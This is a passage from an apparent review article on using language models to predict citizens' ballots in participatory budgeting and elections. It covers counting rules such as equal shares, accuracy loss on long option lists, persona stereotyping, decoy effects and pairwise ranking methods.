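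Much of the human advantage on the 33-project menu comes from how the researchers obtained the ballots. Aarau's voters filled in only the points ballot. The researchers derived a single-choice ballot from it by taking the project with the most points, and an approval ballot by taking every project with any points. Ballots derived from the same original can hardly disagree, whereas the models answered a separate prompt for each format. The survey is a fairer comparison because people voted in all three formats, although they did so one after another and could remember their earlier answers.

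High agreement between formats doesn't mean a model is accurate. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent of the five models because it kept choosing from the same small set of projects. A model that approved the same three projects for every resident in every format would be perfectly consistent, but it would not predict how residents' choices differ.

These percentages are also not comparable with the human-AI scores, because this measure counts matching 0s as well as matching 1s. A single-choice ballot with 33 projects has 1,056 cells in its preference table, and only 32 of them contain a 1, so two ballots for different projects still match in 94% of cells.

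Yang and colleagues used the Zurich students' votes to compare the collective rankings from four formats: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, distributing ten points and ranking five. The average Kendall's tau between formats was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.45 for Llama 2. Llama 2 also often gave out more than the ten points allowed.

### How the counting rule affects agreement

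The models in Majumdar and colleagues' study matched the collective result much better than they matched individual ballots. Under two proportional rules, equal shares and Phragmén's rule, the winners chosen by the models' ballots were on average 69.9% consistent with the real winners. This was 31.6% higher than under greedy selection, the usual rule in participatory budgeting. Some of the improvement over individual scores comes from errors that cancel when many ballots are added together, but this does not explain the large gap between counting rules.

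Greedy selection funds projects in order of popularity, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. Suppose ten residents have CHF 10,000 to spend. Six approve the cinema nights, which cost CHF 10,000. Five of those six also approve the herb garden, which costs CHF 800. The other four residents approve only the bicycle pumps, which cost CHF 4,000. The cinema nights have the most votes and use the entire budget, so the four who wanted pumps get nothing.

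Equal shares gives each resident CHF 1,000 of the budget, which can go only to projects they support. The supporters of a project split its cost, and the rule begins with the project that costs each supporter least. The garden's five supporters pay CHF 160 each, and then the four people who want pumps pay CHF 1,000 each. The cinema's six supporters have CHF 5,200 left between them, which is not enough to fund it. The garden and the pumps win, and nine of the ten residents get something they voted for, compared with six under greedy selection.

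This leaves CHF 5,200 unspent. Aarau's solution was "Add1", according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a fact sheet about the city's vote. This method raises everyone's share in small steps and repeats the calculation as long as the winners fit the real budget.

Under Phragmén's rule, all residents receive money gradually and at the same rate instead of getting their shares at the start. A project wins as soon as its supporters have enough money to pay for it, which they then do. In the example, the garden wins once each resident has received CHF 160, and the pumps win at CHF 1,000. The cinema's supporters could afford it at CHF 1,800, but by then it no longer fits the budget. The winners are the same as under equal shares.

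Suppose a model's ballots omit the cinema for three of its six supporters. Greedy selection would then fund the garden and the pumps instead of the cinema. Equal shares would still fund the garden and the pumps. The garden is so cheap that it would win even if the model identified only one of its five supporters. The pumps are less secure, since three supporters could pay for them only after Add1 had raised everyone's share. Under equal shares, cheap projects can win despite many prediction errors, and Majumdar and colleagues give this as the reason for the higher agreement.

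The number of winners also affects accuracy. Equal shares elected 17 of Aarau's 33 projects and greedy selection elected eight. Picking 17 projects at random would find about 52% of the 17 real winners, while picking eight would find about 24% of the eight. When Majumdar and colleagues allowed for this by comparing equal numbers of winners, equal shares' lead over greedy selection shrank from 31.6% to 22.8%.

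That comparison doesn't remove the effect of cost. Seventeen winners on a budget of CHF 50,000 can cost an average of at most about CHF 2,900, so most of them have to be cheap. Nineteen projects on the Aarau ballot cost CHF 4,000 or less, and the city could have funded all nineteen for CHF 47,000. Even if the models' ballots contained no information about residents, equal shares would probably elect many of these projects because they need so little support.

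Equal shares was also more stable than greedy selection in tests with human ballots alone. When Majumdar and colleagues removed half the voters at random, an average of 1.9 projects entered or left the list of winners under equal shares, compared with 3.6 under greedy selection. With 80% of voters removed, equal shares kept about 83% of its original winners. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal had similarly found that greedy results were highly sensitive to the ballot format and the share of people who took part. Their experiment, reported in *Participatory Budgeting Designs for the Real World* (2023), had 1,800 participants and no AI voters.

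A city that already uses equal shares can therefore expect its list of winners to stay largely the same despite a fair amount of prediction error. But the 69.9% figure doesn't measure how well the models understood Aarau's residents. To measure that, one would have to count random ballots under the same rule and see how much closer the models came to the real result than the random ballots did.

### Filling in for likely abstainers

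Majumdar and colleagues' test with missing voters is closer to how a city might use such predictions. It involved 252 people who had voted and completed surveys before and after the vote. Of these, 126 had low political engagement, 115 had weak digital skills and 106 had little trust in institutions, and some people were in more than one group. The researchers removed one group's ballots at a time and counted the vote, then counted it again with ballots predicted by the model in their place.

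They measured recovery as the share of the lost consistency that came back:

recovery = (consistency with model ballots − consistency without them) / (1 − consistency without them)

If removing the voters lowers consistency with the full result to 80% and adding model ballots raises it to 90%, the ballots have recovered half of the loss. As a control, the researchers removed and replaced randomly chosen groups of voters of the same size.

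When GPT-3.5 supplied ballots for 94 of the 126 people with low engagement and the votes were counted using equal shares, recovery was up to 50% higher than in the control groups. The gain was up to about 40% for people with weak digital skills and 25% for those with little trust. The model's ballots had no significant advantage over the control for voters without these traits, which are typical of abstainers.

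Measured in projects, the effect was small. Under equal shares, the model's ballots corrected two wrong results for the low-engagement group and three for each of the other groups. Each correction either restored a project that should have won or removed one that should have lost. In the control groups, the ballots corrected between 1.3 and 2.4 results on average. The advantage was about 0.7 of a project under equal shares and about 0.5 under greedy selection. One or two close results could produce a difference of this size.

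Under equal shares, recovery was better than in the random control in 15 of 17 districts. Under greedy selection, it was worse than the control in seven districts, by 17% in one of them. With 252 people in 17 districts, the average district had only about 15 voters, so the figures for individual districts are very uncertain. They are still a reason to check what happens to each neighbourhood before using model ballots to fill gaps in turnout.

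Everyone in this experiment had voted. Someone who reports little interest in politics but still votes on local projects may differ from a non-voter with the same survey answers, and the test can't detect such a difference.

### Choosing five projects out of 24

The Zurich experiment shows individual predictions on a long menu more clearly, because Yang and colleagues stated which measure they used and fixed the number of choices on each ballot. They used GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, both from 2023. The menu had one project for every combination of four districts, three subjects (nature, culture and transport) and two prices (CHF 5,000 and CHF 10,000). In the main format, each voter chose exactly five projects.

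Yang and colleagues compared individual ballots by Jaccard similarity. Two ballots of five that share two projects contain eight different projects in total, so their similarity is 2/8 = 0.25. Two random ballots of five from a list of 24 share about one project on average, and their expected similarity is 0.13. We can use this baseline to correct the scores for chance.

| Model | Persona | Similarity to the person's ballot | Corrected for chance | Tau between group rankings |
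|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | No | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 | Yes | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

When given a persona, GPT-4 Turbo matched roughly two of the five projects chosen by the person it was imitating, about twice as many as a random ballot would. So a 2023 model predicted individual choices from a menu of 24 better than chance, but not very well. Its collective ranking was more useful. A tau of 0.54 means it put 77% of project pairs in the same order as the students' combined votes. For comparison, the students' own rankings agreed on about 90% of pairs when the ballot format changed.

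The persona made most of the difference for individual ballots, but GPT-4 Turbo relied on it too heavily. Real students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and their preferred subject. GPT-4 Turbo gave these projects a larger share, as if people voted only for what they had said they liked. Yang and colleagues suggest that the students also considered what would benefit others. Without a persona, GPT-4 Turbo favoured transport projects, especially those for bicycles, perhaps because of a stereotype about students. Llama 2 favoured projects for children and cheaper projects, while the students tended to vote for more expensive ones.

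When the students could approve as many projects as they liked, they chose anywhere from two to all 24. GPT-4 Turbo approved a median of five, with little variation, and Llama 2's ballots clustered around seven. A model that predicts the wrong number of approvals can't reproduce a person's ballot exactly, even if it ranks the projects correctly. This error can't occur when each voter picks one of two candidates.

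Asking the models to reason about their interests before they saw the projects didn't help. GPT-4 Turbo's similarity to individual ballots stayed the same, and Llama 2's fell from 0.21 to 0.19. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 made GPT-4 Turbo's ballots much more varied without a persona, but slightly reduced the agreement between its group ranking and the students', from a tau of 0.39 to 0.37.

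Models from 2026 might do considerably better on the Zurich and Aarau ballots, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with them.

### Seven parties in Germany

Multiparty elections fall between the US and Aarau cases because voters make a single choice from more than two options. Von der Heyde and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 predict votes in the 2017 German federal election from people's social background, left-right position and party identification. According to the summary in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), the model relied heavily on party identification and overestimated support for the Greens and Die Linke, a left-wing party. Party identification strongly predicts votes in Germany, as it does in the United States, but many German voters don't identify with any party, and a left-right position often fits more than one.

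Atkinson and Saproza tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, on a different task. They gave it the views of 6,022 voters from the 2025 German election on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them, then asked which of seven parties each person should vote for. The model's recommendation matched the actual vote for just over a third of respondents, compared with about 14% for picking a party at random.

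This measures advice, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake. People choose parties for many reasons besides three policy issues, and the prompt left out party identification, age and education. The study also includes a more suitable standard, a formula that uses experts' ratings of the parties' positions to recommend the party closest to the voter on the three issues. Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of respondents.

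Gemini's disagreements with the formula were systematic. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, compared with 19% for the formula, though only 15% had voted for the party. It recommended Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Most of the differences were between parties on the same side of politics. Gemini often recommended the AfD to voters whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and it recommended the centre-left SPD to many of those matched with Die Linke.

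With seven parties, a model can place a voter on the correct side and still name the wrong party. This kind of error doesn't show up in a two-candidate election, because each side has only one candidate.

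## Why models do worse on longer menus

A longer menu gives a model more chances to be wrong, so accuracy falls even if the model compares any two options as well as before. Three other causes may add to the fall. The model may compare options less well when a prompt contains many of them. The persona may contain too little information to separate options that appeal to the same kind of voter. People's preferences may also change with the menu in ways the model doesn't reproduce. A city needs to know which cause applies, because rearranging a prompt can make comparisons easier but can't supply missing facts about a resident.

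### Comparing many options in one prompt

The most detailed evidence on prompts with many options comes from *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on questions with one correct answer and between 5 and 160 options. The tasks included finding the passage that helps to answer a question and matching a hospital patient with a diagnosis. Accuracy fell on every task and in every family of models. On the diagnosis task, the small model Phi-4-mini fell from 85.0% with five options to 9.0% with 160. GPT-5.4, a much stronger commercial model, fell from 98.5% to 77.5% over the same range, and to 49.0% with 640 options.

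*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* reports a similar decline on a different task, finding the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake. The researchers used the same 30 incorrect sentences at every menu size and redrew the correct sentences around them 1,000 times. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.8% with four sentences to 85.7% with 100. When the correct sentences were all easy ones, it fell by only about one point.

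The Plackett–Luce model gives a rough estimate of how far accuracy should have fallen from the larger number of options alone. With five options, GPT-5.4 picked the correct one 98.5% of the time, which means odds of about 66 to 1 over the four other options together, or about 263 to 1 over each. With 159 other options, the predicted accuracy is 263/(263 + 159), or 62%.

| Model | Task | Short menu | Long menu | Predicted for long menu |
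|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Diagnosis | 98.5% (5 options) | 77.5% (160) | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Diagnosis | 98.5% (5) | 49.0% (640) | 29% |
| Phi-4-mini | Diagnosis | 85.0% (5) | 9.0% (160) | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B | Finding a passage | 99.3% (5) | 91.2% (160) | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Finding a passage | 95.3% (5) | 62.2% (160) | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Spelling, harder sentences | 98.8% (4) | 85.7% (100) | 72% |
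| EXAONE 4.0 | Spelling, easy sentences | 99.8% (4) | 71.4% (100) | 95% |

Most of these models did better on the long menu than the formula predicts. The predictions are rough. GPT-5.4 made only three errors in 200 on the short menu, and one more error would lower its predicted accuracy from 62% to 55%, while one fewer would raise it to 71%. The competing options also differ in strength, so accuracy falls less steeply than the formula predicts. Only EXAONE 4.0 fell so much further than predicted that the drop alone points to another cause.

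Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the options the same and change only their order. Lin and colleagues kept the wrong answers fixed and moved the right one to different places in the list. The later it came, the less often the models chose it, and this effect grew with the number of options. For lists of 80, they also recorded which wrong answer the model chose when the right one was missing, then inserted the right answer at different points. The later they inserted it, the more often the model kept its wrong choice.

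In the diagnosis task with 160 options, between 46% and 81% of a model's answers came from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. The pattern remained when the researchers numbered the options backwards, so a bias toward small numbers doesn't explain it. The weight a model's internal calculations give to each part of the prompt doesn't explain it either, because Phi-4-mini gave more weight to later options and still mostly chose early ones.

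Lin and colleagues also measured how close each decision was. A model's score for an option is the logarithm of the probability that it will write that option's number. They call the right answer's score minus its best rival's score the "gold margin". This margin shrank steadily as menus grew and sometimes became negative, which means a wrong answer scored highest. Most of the change came from the right answer, whose score fell sharply while the rivals' scores stayed fairly stable.

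This result describes the decline more than it explains it. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so extra options take probability from the existing ones. The best of 159 wrong answers will also usually be stronger than the best of four. These two effects could lower the right answer's score and leave the best wrong answer's score roughly unchanged, even if the model judged each option exactly as before. It would be cleaner to measure the difference in score between the right answer and the same wrong answer on both menus.

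### Length and reasoning

A prompt with 160 options is also much longer than one with five, and models sometimes do worse on long texts. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of options, Lin and colleagues kept the options the same and added up to 7,520 tokens (words or pieces of words) of neutral filler. On the passage task, average accuracy rose by 6.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 1.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, and fell by 0.4 for Qwen3-30B. On the diagnosis task, it fell by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Length may therefore explain a small part of the decline in diagnosis, but adding options reduced accuracy much more than adding filler did.

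The control has two weaknesses. The filler was one short passage repeated many times, which is probably easier to ignore than a list of plausible diagnoses, and the prompts with 160 options were about twice as long as the largest amount of filler. But *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* used its own padding tests and reached the same conclusion. The question of prompt length hardly matters for a city ballot, because a list of 33 project titles and their costs is short.

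Asking the model to reason step by step raised accuracy but didn't stop it from falling as menus got longer. Lin and colleagues also tried having the model criticise its first answer, showing it worked examples, and having it compare options two at a time before combining the results. Accuracy still fell a lot on long menus with all of these methods. They ran these tests on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, so the finding may not apply to large models trained specifically to reason.

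### Two ways to rearrange the comparison

Lin and colleagues tested two procedures that need no further training. One works like a knockout tournament:

1. Split the options into small groups.
2. Ask the model to choose one option from each group.
3. Put the winners into new groups and repeat until one option is left.

Splitting Aarau's 33 projects into groups of up to ten would require five questions, four for the groups and one for the final. The method's weakness is that a good option eliminated early can't return. Groups of 10 or 20 worked better than smaller ones, probably because they needed fewer rounds, so the right answer had fewer chances to be eliminated.

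The other procedure reduces the influence of any single order:

1. Shuffle the full list several times.
2. Ask the model to choose one option from each shuffled list.
3. Collect the different options it chose.
4. If there is more than one, ask it to choose among them.

With this method, the model has to pick the right answer in only one of the shuffled rounds for it to reach the final comparison. On long menus, several other options usually reach that comparison too, so the result depends on which one the model picks there. More shuffles helped only up to a point.

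Lin and colleagues report that the tournament and shuffling methods each raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 options, on the passage and diagnosis tasks. They separately compared how many questions each method required on the passage task. Asking a single question gave 57.5% accuracy. The tournament reached 71.0% with 42 questions per example, and shuffling reached 76.5% with an average of 5.8.

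The tournament result is strong evidence that the long list itself lowered accuracy. If the model had given each option the same score regardless of which other options were listed, the highest-scoring option would have won both the tournament and the single question. The 13.5-point gain must therefore come from the smaller menus.

The gain from shuffling is less certain because two of the paper's figures conflict. When Lin and colleagues repeated the method with five different sets of random orders, apparently on the same task with the same model, average accuracy was 54.4%, lower than the 57.5% for a single question. They don't explain the difference.

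Newer models also seem to gain less from shuffling. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked six language models the same 1,700 exam questions in eight different orders and took each model's most common answer. The gains in accuracy ranged from 0.5 points for GPT-6.1-sol to 5.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. But most of these questions had ten options or fewer, and a plain vote can't select a right answer that a model gives in only one or two orders.

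### Changed answers on legal questions

Song and colleagues included 500 legal questions in that set, 125 each with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. They counted how often a model gave more than one answer to the same question across the eight orders. Jev, the commercial model that assigns probabilities to labels, did so on about 21% of the four-option questions and on 68% to 74% of the 32-option questions, depending on the version. All six language models also changed their answers more often, and were less accurate, with 32 options than with four.

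The four groups contain different questions, so the 32-option questions may have been harder. Across all 1,700 questions, Jev's answers didn't become steadily less stable between four and ten options. They also changed far more often on hard questions than on easy ones with the same number of options.

Order also doesn't explain every changed answer. When Song and colleagues asked each question eight times without shuffling, the language models still often changed their answers. Shuffling raised the share of questions with changed answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points for these models, compared with about 26 for Jev. A tester who sees unstable answers on a 33-project ballot should therefore repeat the original order before attributing the instability to order.

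### Why a right answer is different from a favourite

All these experiments use questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the other options, and the prompt or the model's general knowledge usually contains enough information to find it. A resident's favourite project is harder to predict because several projects may be almost equally attractive, the resident may choose differently next week, and the persona may not indicate which project they prefer. A model could therefore compare 33 projects perfectly by its own estimates and still predict the wrong favourite for most residents.

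The experiments therefore show that long lists can damage a model's comparisons, but not how much of the fall in Aarau this explains. Nobody appears to have tried the tournament or the shuffling procedure on real people's policy preferences. A city could easily test the tournament by having the model predict each resident's favourite both from the full list and through a tournament, using the same residents, personas and projects. If the tournament predicts more favourites correctly, the long list was part of the problem.

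### Too little information about the person

Party identity predicts a vote between a Democrat and a Republican far better than a choice between a playground and a bicycle path. Many options on a long list appeal to the same side of politics, and the persona may not indicate which of them the person would prefer.

Suppose, as an idealised example, that a persona reveals only which side of politics a person is on, and that half the options appeal to each side. With two options, the model always picks the favourite. With four, two appeal to the person's side, so the model has to guess between them and is right half the time. With 32, it has to guess among 16, and its accuracy falls to about 6%. A better model or prompt could not improve on that, because the persona doesn't contain the information needed to choose among those 16.

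Accuracy can differ between questions with the same number of options. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the demographics of people surveyed in Taiwan and 28 of their survey answers, then had the models predict 14 others. On average, the models correctly predicted 67.2% of answers about which party would do most to improve welfare, but only 46.6% of answers about the value of a strong leader who could ignore parliament. Both questions had five possible answers. The gap could partly reflect differences in how many people chose the most common answer to each question, but it fits the broader pattern that attitudes tied to party were easier to predict.

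A conventional statistical model that used only demographics predicted 47.0% of answers, only slightly better than the 46.6% from always guessing the most common one. Another conventional model that also had the 28 survey answers reached 58.3%. The best language model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, reached 52.1% without any training on other respondents, while the conventional models were trained on about 960 of them.

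### How far models rely on party

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested how models use the details in a persona. Their draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compares predictions with the answers of more than 17,000 Americans to 30 policy questions from 2021, about subjects such as abortion, guns, health care and trade. The abstract gives the number of models as 18, though the tables list about 30, including GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each prediction was a choice between supporting and opposing a policy.

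The commercial models were right about 71% of the time on average, and the best reached 72%. They did better than always guessing the majority view, so they learned something from the personas. That guess would have been right about 57% of the time, which we calculated from the error reductions that Shor and colleagues report.

To find out what the models had learned, Shor and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to the real answers and to the simulated ones, estimating how strongly each characteristic, such as party, race or age, is related to support for a policy. Party had much more weight in the simulated answers than in the real ones, and the models made poor use of the other characteristics. The researchers infer that the models were largely reproducing stereotypes of what Democrats and Republicans believe.

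A stereotype of this kind can be accurate enough for a question that divides the parties. But it doesn't predict well the views of people who disagree with their party, and it can't rank the many options on a long menu that the party's supporters might like. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of support for a policy were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the whole sample, but by 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans, evidently because errors in opposite directions cancelled when the groups were combined.

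Shor and colleagues conclude that models do worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo support this only in part. The model's average error was larger for Black Democrats (21 points) than for white Democrats (17), but slightly smaller for Black Republicans (27) than for white Republicans (29). The sample included only 121 Black Republicans, so the comparison between Republicans is uncertain.

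The order of the details in a persona also affected predictions. Shor and colleagues described the same 200 people to GPT-3.5 Turbo with their details in 100 random orders. Predicted support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. A tester who compares a short persona with a long one should therefore shuffle the details, or they could mistake an effect of order for an effect of the extra information.

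### When more information doesn't help

Adding facts to a persona helps only if the model uses them. Peng and colleagues also tested versions of their simulated people ("digital twins") built from only 14 demographic facts. These scored 0.746 against the detailed versions' 0.748, a difference that could be chance. The two versions' answers were also much closer to each other than the detailed versions' answers were to the real person's. The extra detail did help predict who would score higher or lower than others, raising the average correlation with real answers from 0.145 to 0.197.

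The relevance of the information probably matters more than its quantity. Most of those 500 questions measured personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, which may have little to do with a new question. In Aarau, by contrast, a few answers about which types of project people preferred made a clear difference.

To check whether the information is missing or just unused, a tester can train a conventional model on the same personal details. If it does much better than the language model, the details contain useful information that the language model fails to use. This happened with Taiwan's most divisive political question, whether the island should move towards independence or unification with China. A conventional model exactly predicted 56.1% of answers on a scale from 0 to 10, while the language models predicted 23.3%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the language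 models hedge.

Another test is to compare accuracy on pairs of proposals from rival parties with accuracy on pairs from the same party. If accuracy is much lower within parties, the model depends on political identity. Gudiño-Rosero used pairs from the same Brazilian candidate's programme for this reason. On choices that party loyalty could predict, the fine-tuned models beat a rule based only on political orientation in 21 of 24 comparisons, by up to 15 points. So training on other people's choices can teach a model more than political orientation.

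A tester can also change only the party in a persona. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) did this, holding 12 other characteristics fixed, in a study of how simulated people change their minds after reading a policy briefing. Both the party label and the other characteristics affected the result. If changing a resident's party alters most predictions on a city ballot but changing their stated interest in sport alters almost none, the model is probably relying on a stereotype.

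### When the menu changes what people want

Even a model with full information about a person could predict their choices wrongly if it treated their preferences as the same on every menu. Suppose residents are choosing between a large playground with eight pieces of equipment for CHF 25,000 and a small one with four pieces for CHF 10,000. Someone then proposes a second small playground, with three pieces for CHF 12,000. Hardly anyone should want this new option, because the first small playground is cheaper and has more equipment. But adding it may make the first small playground more popular.

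Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and they call the inferior option a decoy. The decoy has to be clearly worse than one option but not clearly worse than the other. Here it has less equipment than the large playground but costs less than half as much, so it isn't clearly worse. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard experiment, which Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. Some people choose between two products, others choose from the same two plus a decoy, and the researchers compare how many in each group choose the product that the decoy resembles.

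The Plackett–Luce model can't produce this result, because in that model a new option can only lower the shares of the others. A prediction method that gives each project a fixed score for each resident and picks the highest-scoring one would also miss the effect.

Peng and colleagues tested 501 people and their digital twins, which were simulated by GPT-4.1. Each made three imaginary purchases involving printers, televisions and telephone plans. One choice had two options, one included a decoy, and one included a more extreme product meant to make another look like a sensible compromise. They wrote new product descriptions that GPT-4.1 could not have seen in training.

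The people showed the attraction effect, estimated to be roughly equivalent to raising a product's share from 50% to 59%. The twins didn't show it, and their estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Neither group showed the expected compromise effect overall, although people who took longer to answer did.

The twins were also poor at predicting individual choices. They were right 58% of the time with two options, 59% with a decoy and 55% with a compromise option. Accuracy hardly fell when a third option was added, even though the accuracy expected from guessing fell from 50% to 33%. Three options may still be harder to predict than two, because if few people want the decoy, a menu of three is in practice a choice between two.

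Some language models do show the attraction effect. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 themselves chose between job candidates, and both favoured a candidate more when a similar but weaker one was on the list. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that 17 models were often far more sensitive than people to how a shop presented its products. Changing the order of products moved people's choices by about 4 percentage points and price differences moved them by about 9, while some models' choices moved by more than 90 points in response to such cues.

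A model's answers can therefore depend heavily on the menu, but in a different way from people's answers. Familiar experiments may also mislead. Peng and colleagues found that the twins strongly favoured the default in a famous organ donation experiment, while the people they represented showed no clear effect. In a modified experiment on green energy, the result was reversed. The twins seem to have reproduced the famous experiment's published finding, so a test for policy menus should use new proposals instead of textbook examples.

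A city could test whether this matters on a ballot by showing some residents two proposals and others the same two plus an inferior version of one, then checking whether the model predicts the change in support. The effect probably explains little of a fall in accuracy like Aarau's, because it requires a particular relationship between options and moved choices by only about nine points in the shopping study. It could still change the winner when two projects have similar support.

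### Choosing a remedy

Each remedy addresses a different part of the problem, and the tournament could make one part worse. If two similar playgrounds fall into different groups, the model never compares them, although that comparison influenced residents who saw the full ballot.

| Remedy | Crowded comparison | Missing information | Menu-dependent preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament of small groups | Can help, but early mistakes are final | No help | May remove comparisons that influenced people |
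| Shuffling and combining | Can help when order causes the errors | No help | No help |
| Asking residents about relevant interests | No help | Can help if the model uses the answers | No help |
| Fine-tuning on real ballots from the same menu | Might help | Teaches local tastes, but not a resident's unstated ones | Might help, since the ballots reflect the full menu |

Better information about residents looks like the most promising place to start improving accuracy on a ballot like Aarau's. Majumdar and colleagues' neural network also scored low there, and it didn't use a prompt, so a crowded prompt can't explain its result. GPT-5.4 chose correctly among 160 diagnoses more than three-quarters of the time, so a strong model should be able to handle a list of 33 projects if the persona contains the relevant facts.

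## Asking about two proposals at a time

The usual way to rank many proposals with a language model is to ask it about two at a time. This keeps each prompt at the size where language models are most accurate, and the proposals can then be ranked by how often the model picks each one.

Qin, Jagerman and colleagues at Google used this method to rank search results in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023). They argued that the models of the time did not fully understand prompts to score each document or rank a whole list, and that comparing two documents was easier. With pairs, a model of 20 billion parameters did about as well as the best earlier method, which used GPT-4, a model they estimated to be 50 times larger. The models judged which of two documents better answered a query, so the result supports asking about pairs but doesn't show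 that models can predict votes.

### From pairs to a ranking

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the pairs. Asking about every possible pair gives the most information, but a random selection can work if each proposal appears often enough.
2. Ask about each pair twice, with the two proposals in opposite orders.
3. Apply a rule, fixed in advance, to pairs where the two answers conflict.
4. Calculate each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, and rank the proposals by win rate.

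Gudiño and colleagues define the win rate of proposal *i* as

*W*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢⱼ + *w*ⱼᵢ)

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *i* beat *j*. The formula works for one person's choices or for a whole group's choices added together.

Suppose a model predicts that a resident of Aarau prefers the cinema nights to the bicycle pumps and to the herb garden, in whichever order the prompt lists them. Between the pumps and the garden, it picks whichever is listed first, so its answers for the two orders conflict. If we count this conflict as half a win for each, the cinema wins both its comparisons (100%) and ranks first, while the pumps and the garden each win half a comparison out of two (25%) and tie for second.

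Dropping the conflicting pair would leave the pumps and the garden with only the one comparison each of them lost, so their win rates would fall to 0%. If a tester drops many pairs this way, mostly clear contests remain, and the proposals look further apart than they are. When the model's software reports probabilities, it is better to average them across the two orders. If the cinema gets 90% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, its average is 65%, so it wins narrowly.

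Asking in only one order is the worst choice, because a model that always picks the first proposal would produce a ranking that depends entirely on how the tester arranged the pairs. If the tester asks in both orders, every pair is a tie for such a model and every proposal has a 50% win rate, which makes the failure obvious.

Conflicts also limit accuracy. When a model's two answers conflict, exactly one matches the person's real choice, so accuracy on these pairs is 50%. A model that gives conflicting answers on 30% of pairs and is right on 80% of the others has an overall accuracy of 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%.

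### The cost of ranking 67 proposals

The Brazilian experiment used 67 proposals, which make 67 × 66 / 2 = 2,211 pairs. Asking about each pair in both orders takes 4,422 prompts per person, or about 1.2 million for the 267 people in the study.

| Method | Comparisons per person | Prompts with both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 2,211 | 4,422 |
| Each proposal against 10 random others | 335 | 670 |
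| Sorting | about 400 | about 800 |
| Knockout to find the favourite only | 66 | 132 |

The figure for sorting comes from a rule of thumb, *n* × log₂ *n* comparisons for *n* options. The insertion method described earlier, which adds one proposal at a time by comparing it with the middle of the list so far, needs at most 342 comparisons for 67 proposals.

Sorting takes fewer questions than asking about every pair because we assume that the answers are transitive. If the cinema has beaten the pumps and the pumps have beaten the garden, we don't ask about the cinema and the garden. But a single wrong answer can put a proposal far from its correct place. Suppose we have already sorted 63 proposals and want to insert one that the person likes best of all. We first compare it with the proposal in the middle, the 32nd. If the model gets this comparison wrong, the new proposal can finish no higher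 than 33rd, even if every later answer is right. If we ask about every pair instead, the same mistake only reduces the favourite's wins from 63 to 62.

Finding the right place among those 63 proposals takes six comparisons. A model that is right 76.7% of the time would get all six right only about 20% of the time if its errors were independent. The real figure is probably higher, because a clear favourite is easier to compare with a middling proposal than with a close rival, but the last few comparisons are usually between close rivals.

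With sorting, the tester also can't rank proposals by counting wins. Sorting mostly compares proposals of similar rank, so a strong proposal can win less often than a weaker one that faced weaker rivals. The tester has to use the order the sort produces or fit a model such as Bradley–Terry, which accounts for the strength of each proposal's rivals.

A computer comparing every pair can send thousands of these short prompts at once. Sorting allows fewer simultaneous prompts, since each question depends on earlier answers. With several hundred prompts per person, random pairs are a reasonable compromise, because no single answer can move a proposal very far in the ranking.

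### The Brazilian experiment

Gudiño and colleagues ran the most detailed test of pairwise prediction on real policy proposals. Their data come from Brazucracia, a website where volunteers built a government programme during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site showed two proposals at a time, such as expanding clean energy and strengthening a programme of subsidised pharmacies, and asked which should have priority. They used 8,719 choices by 267 people, about 33 each.

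The paper describes the proposals as coming from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, but its full list includes seven from a third candidate, Ciro Gomes. The list attributes 24 of the others to Lula alone, 21 to Bolsonaro alone and 15 to both.

Each persona listed a person's age group, sex, education, political orientation and location, including whether they lived in a city or the countryside. After fine-tuning on half the participants, LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model from 2023, correctly predicted 76.7% of the other half's choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 70.4%, Mistral 7B 69.4% and Falcon 7B 69.3%. BERT, a much smaller and older type of language model, scored 50.8%, about the same as a coin toss.

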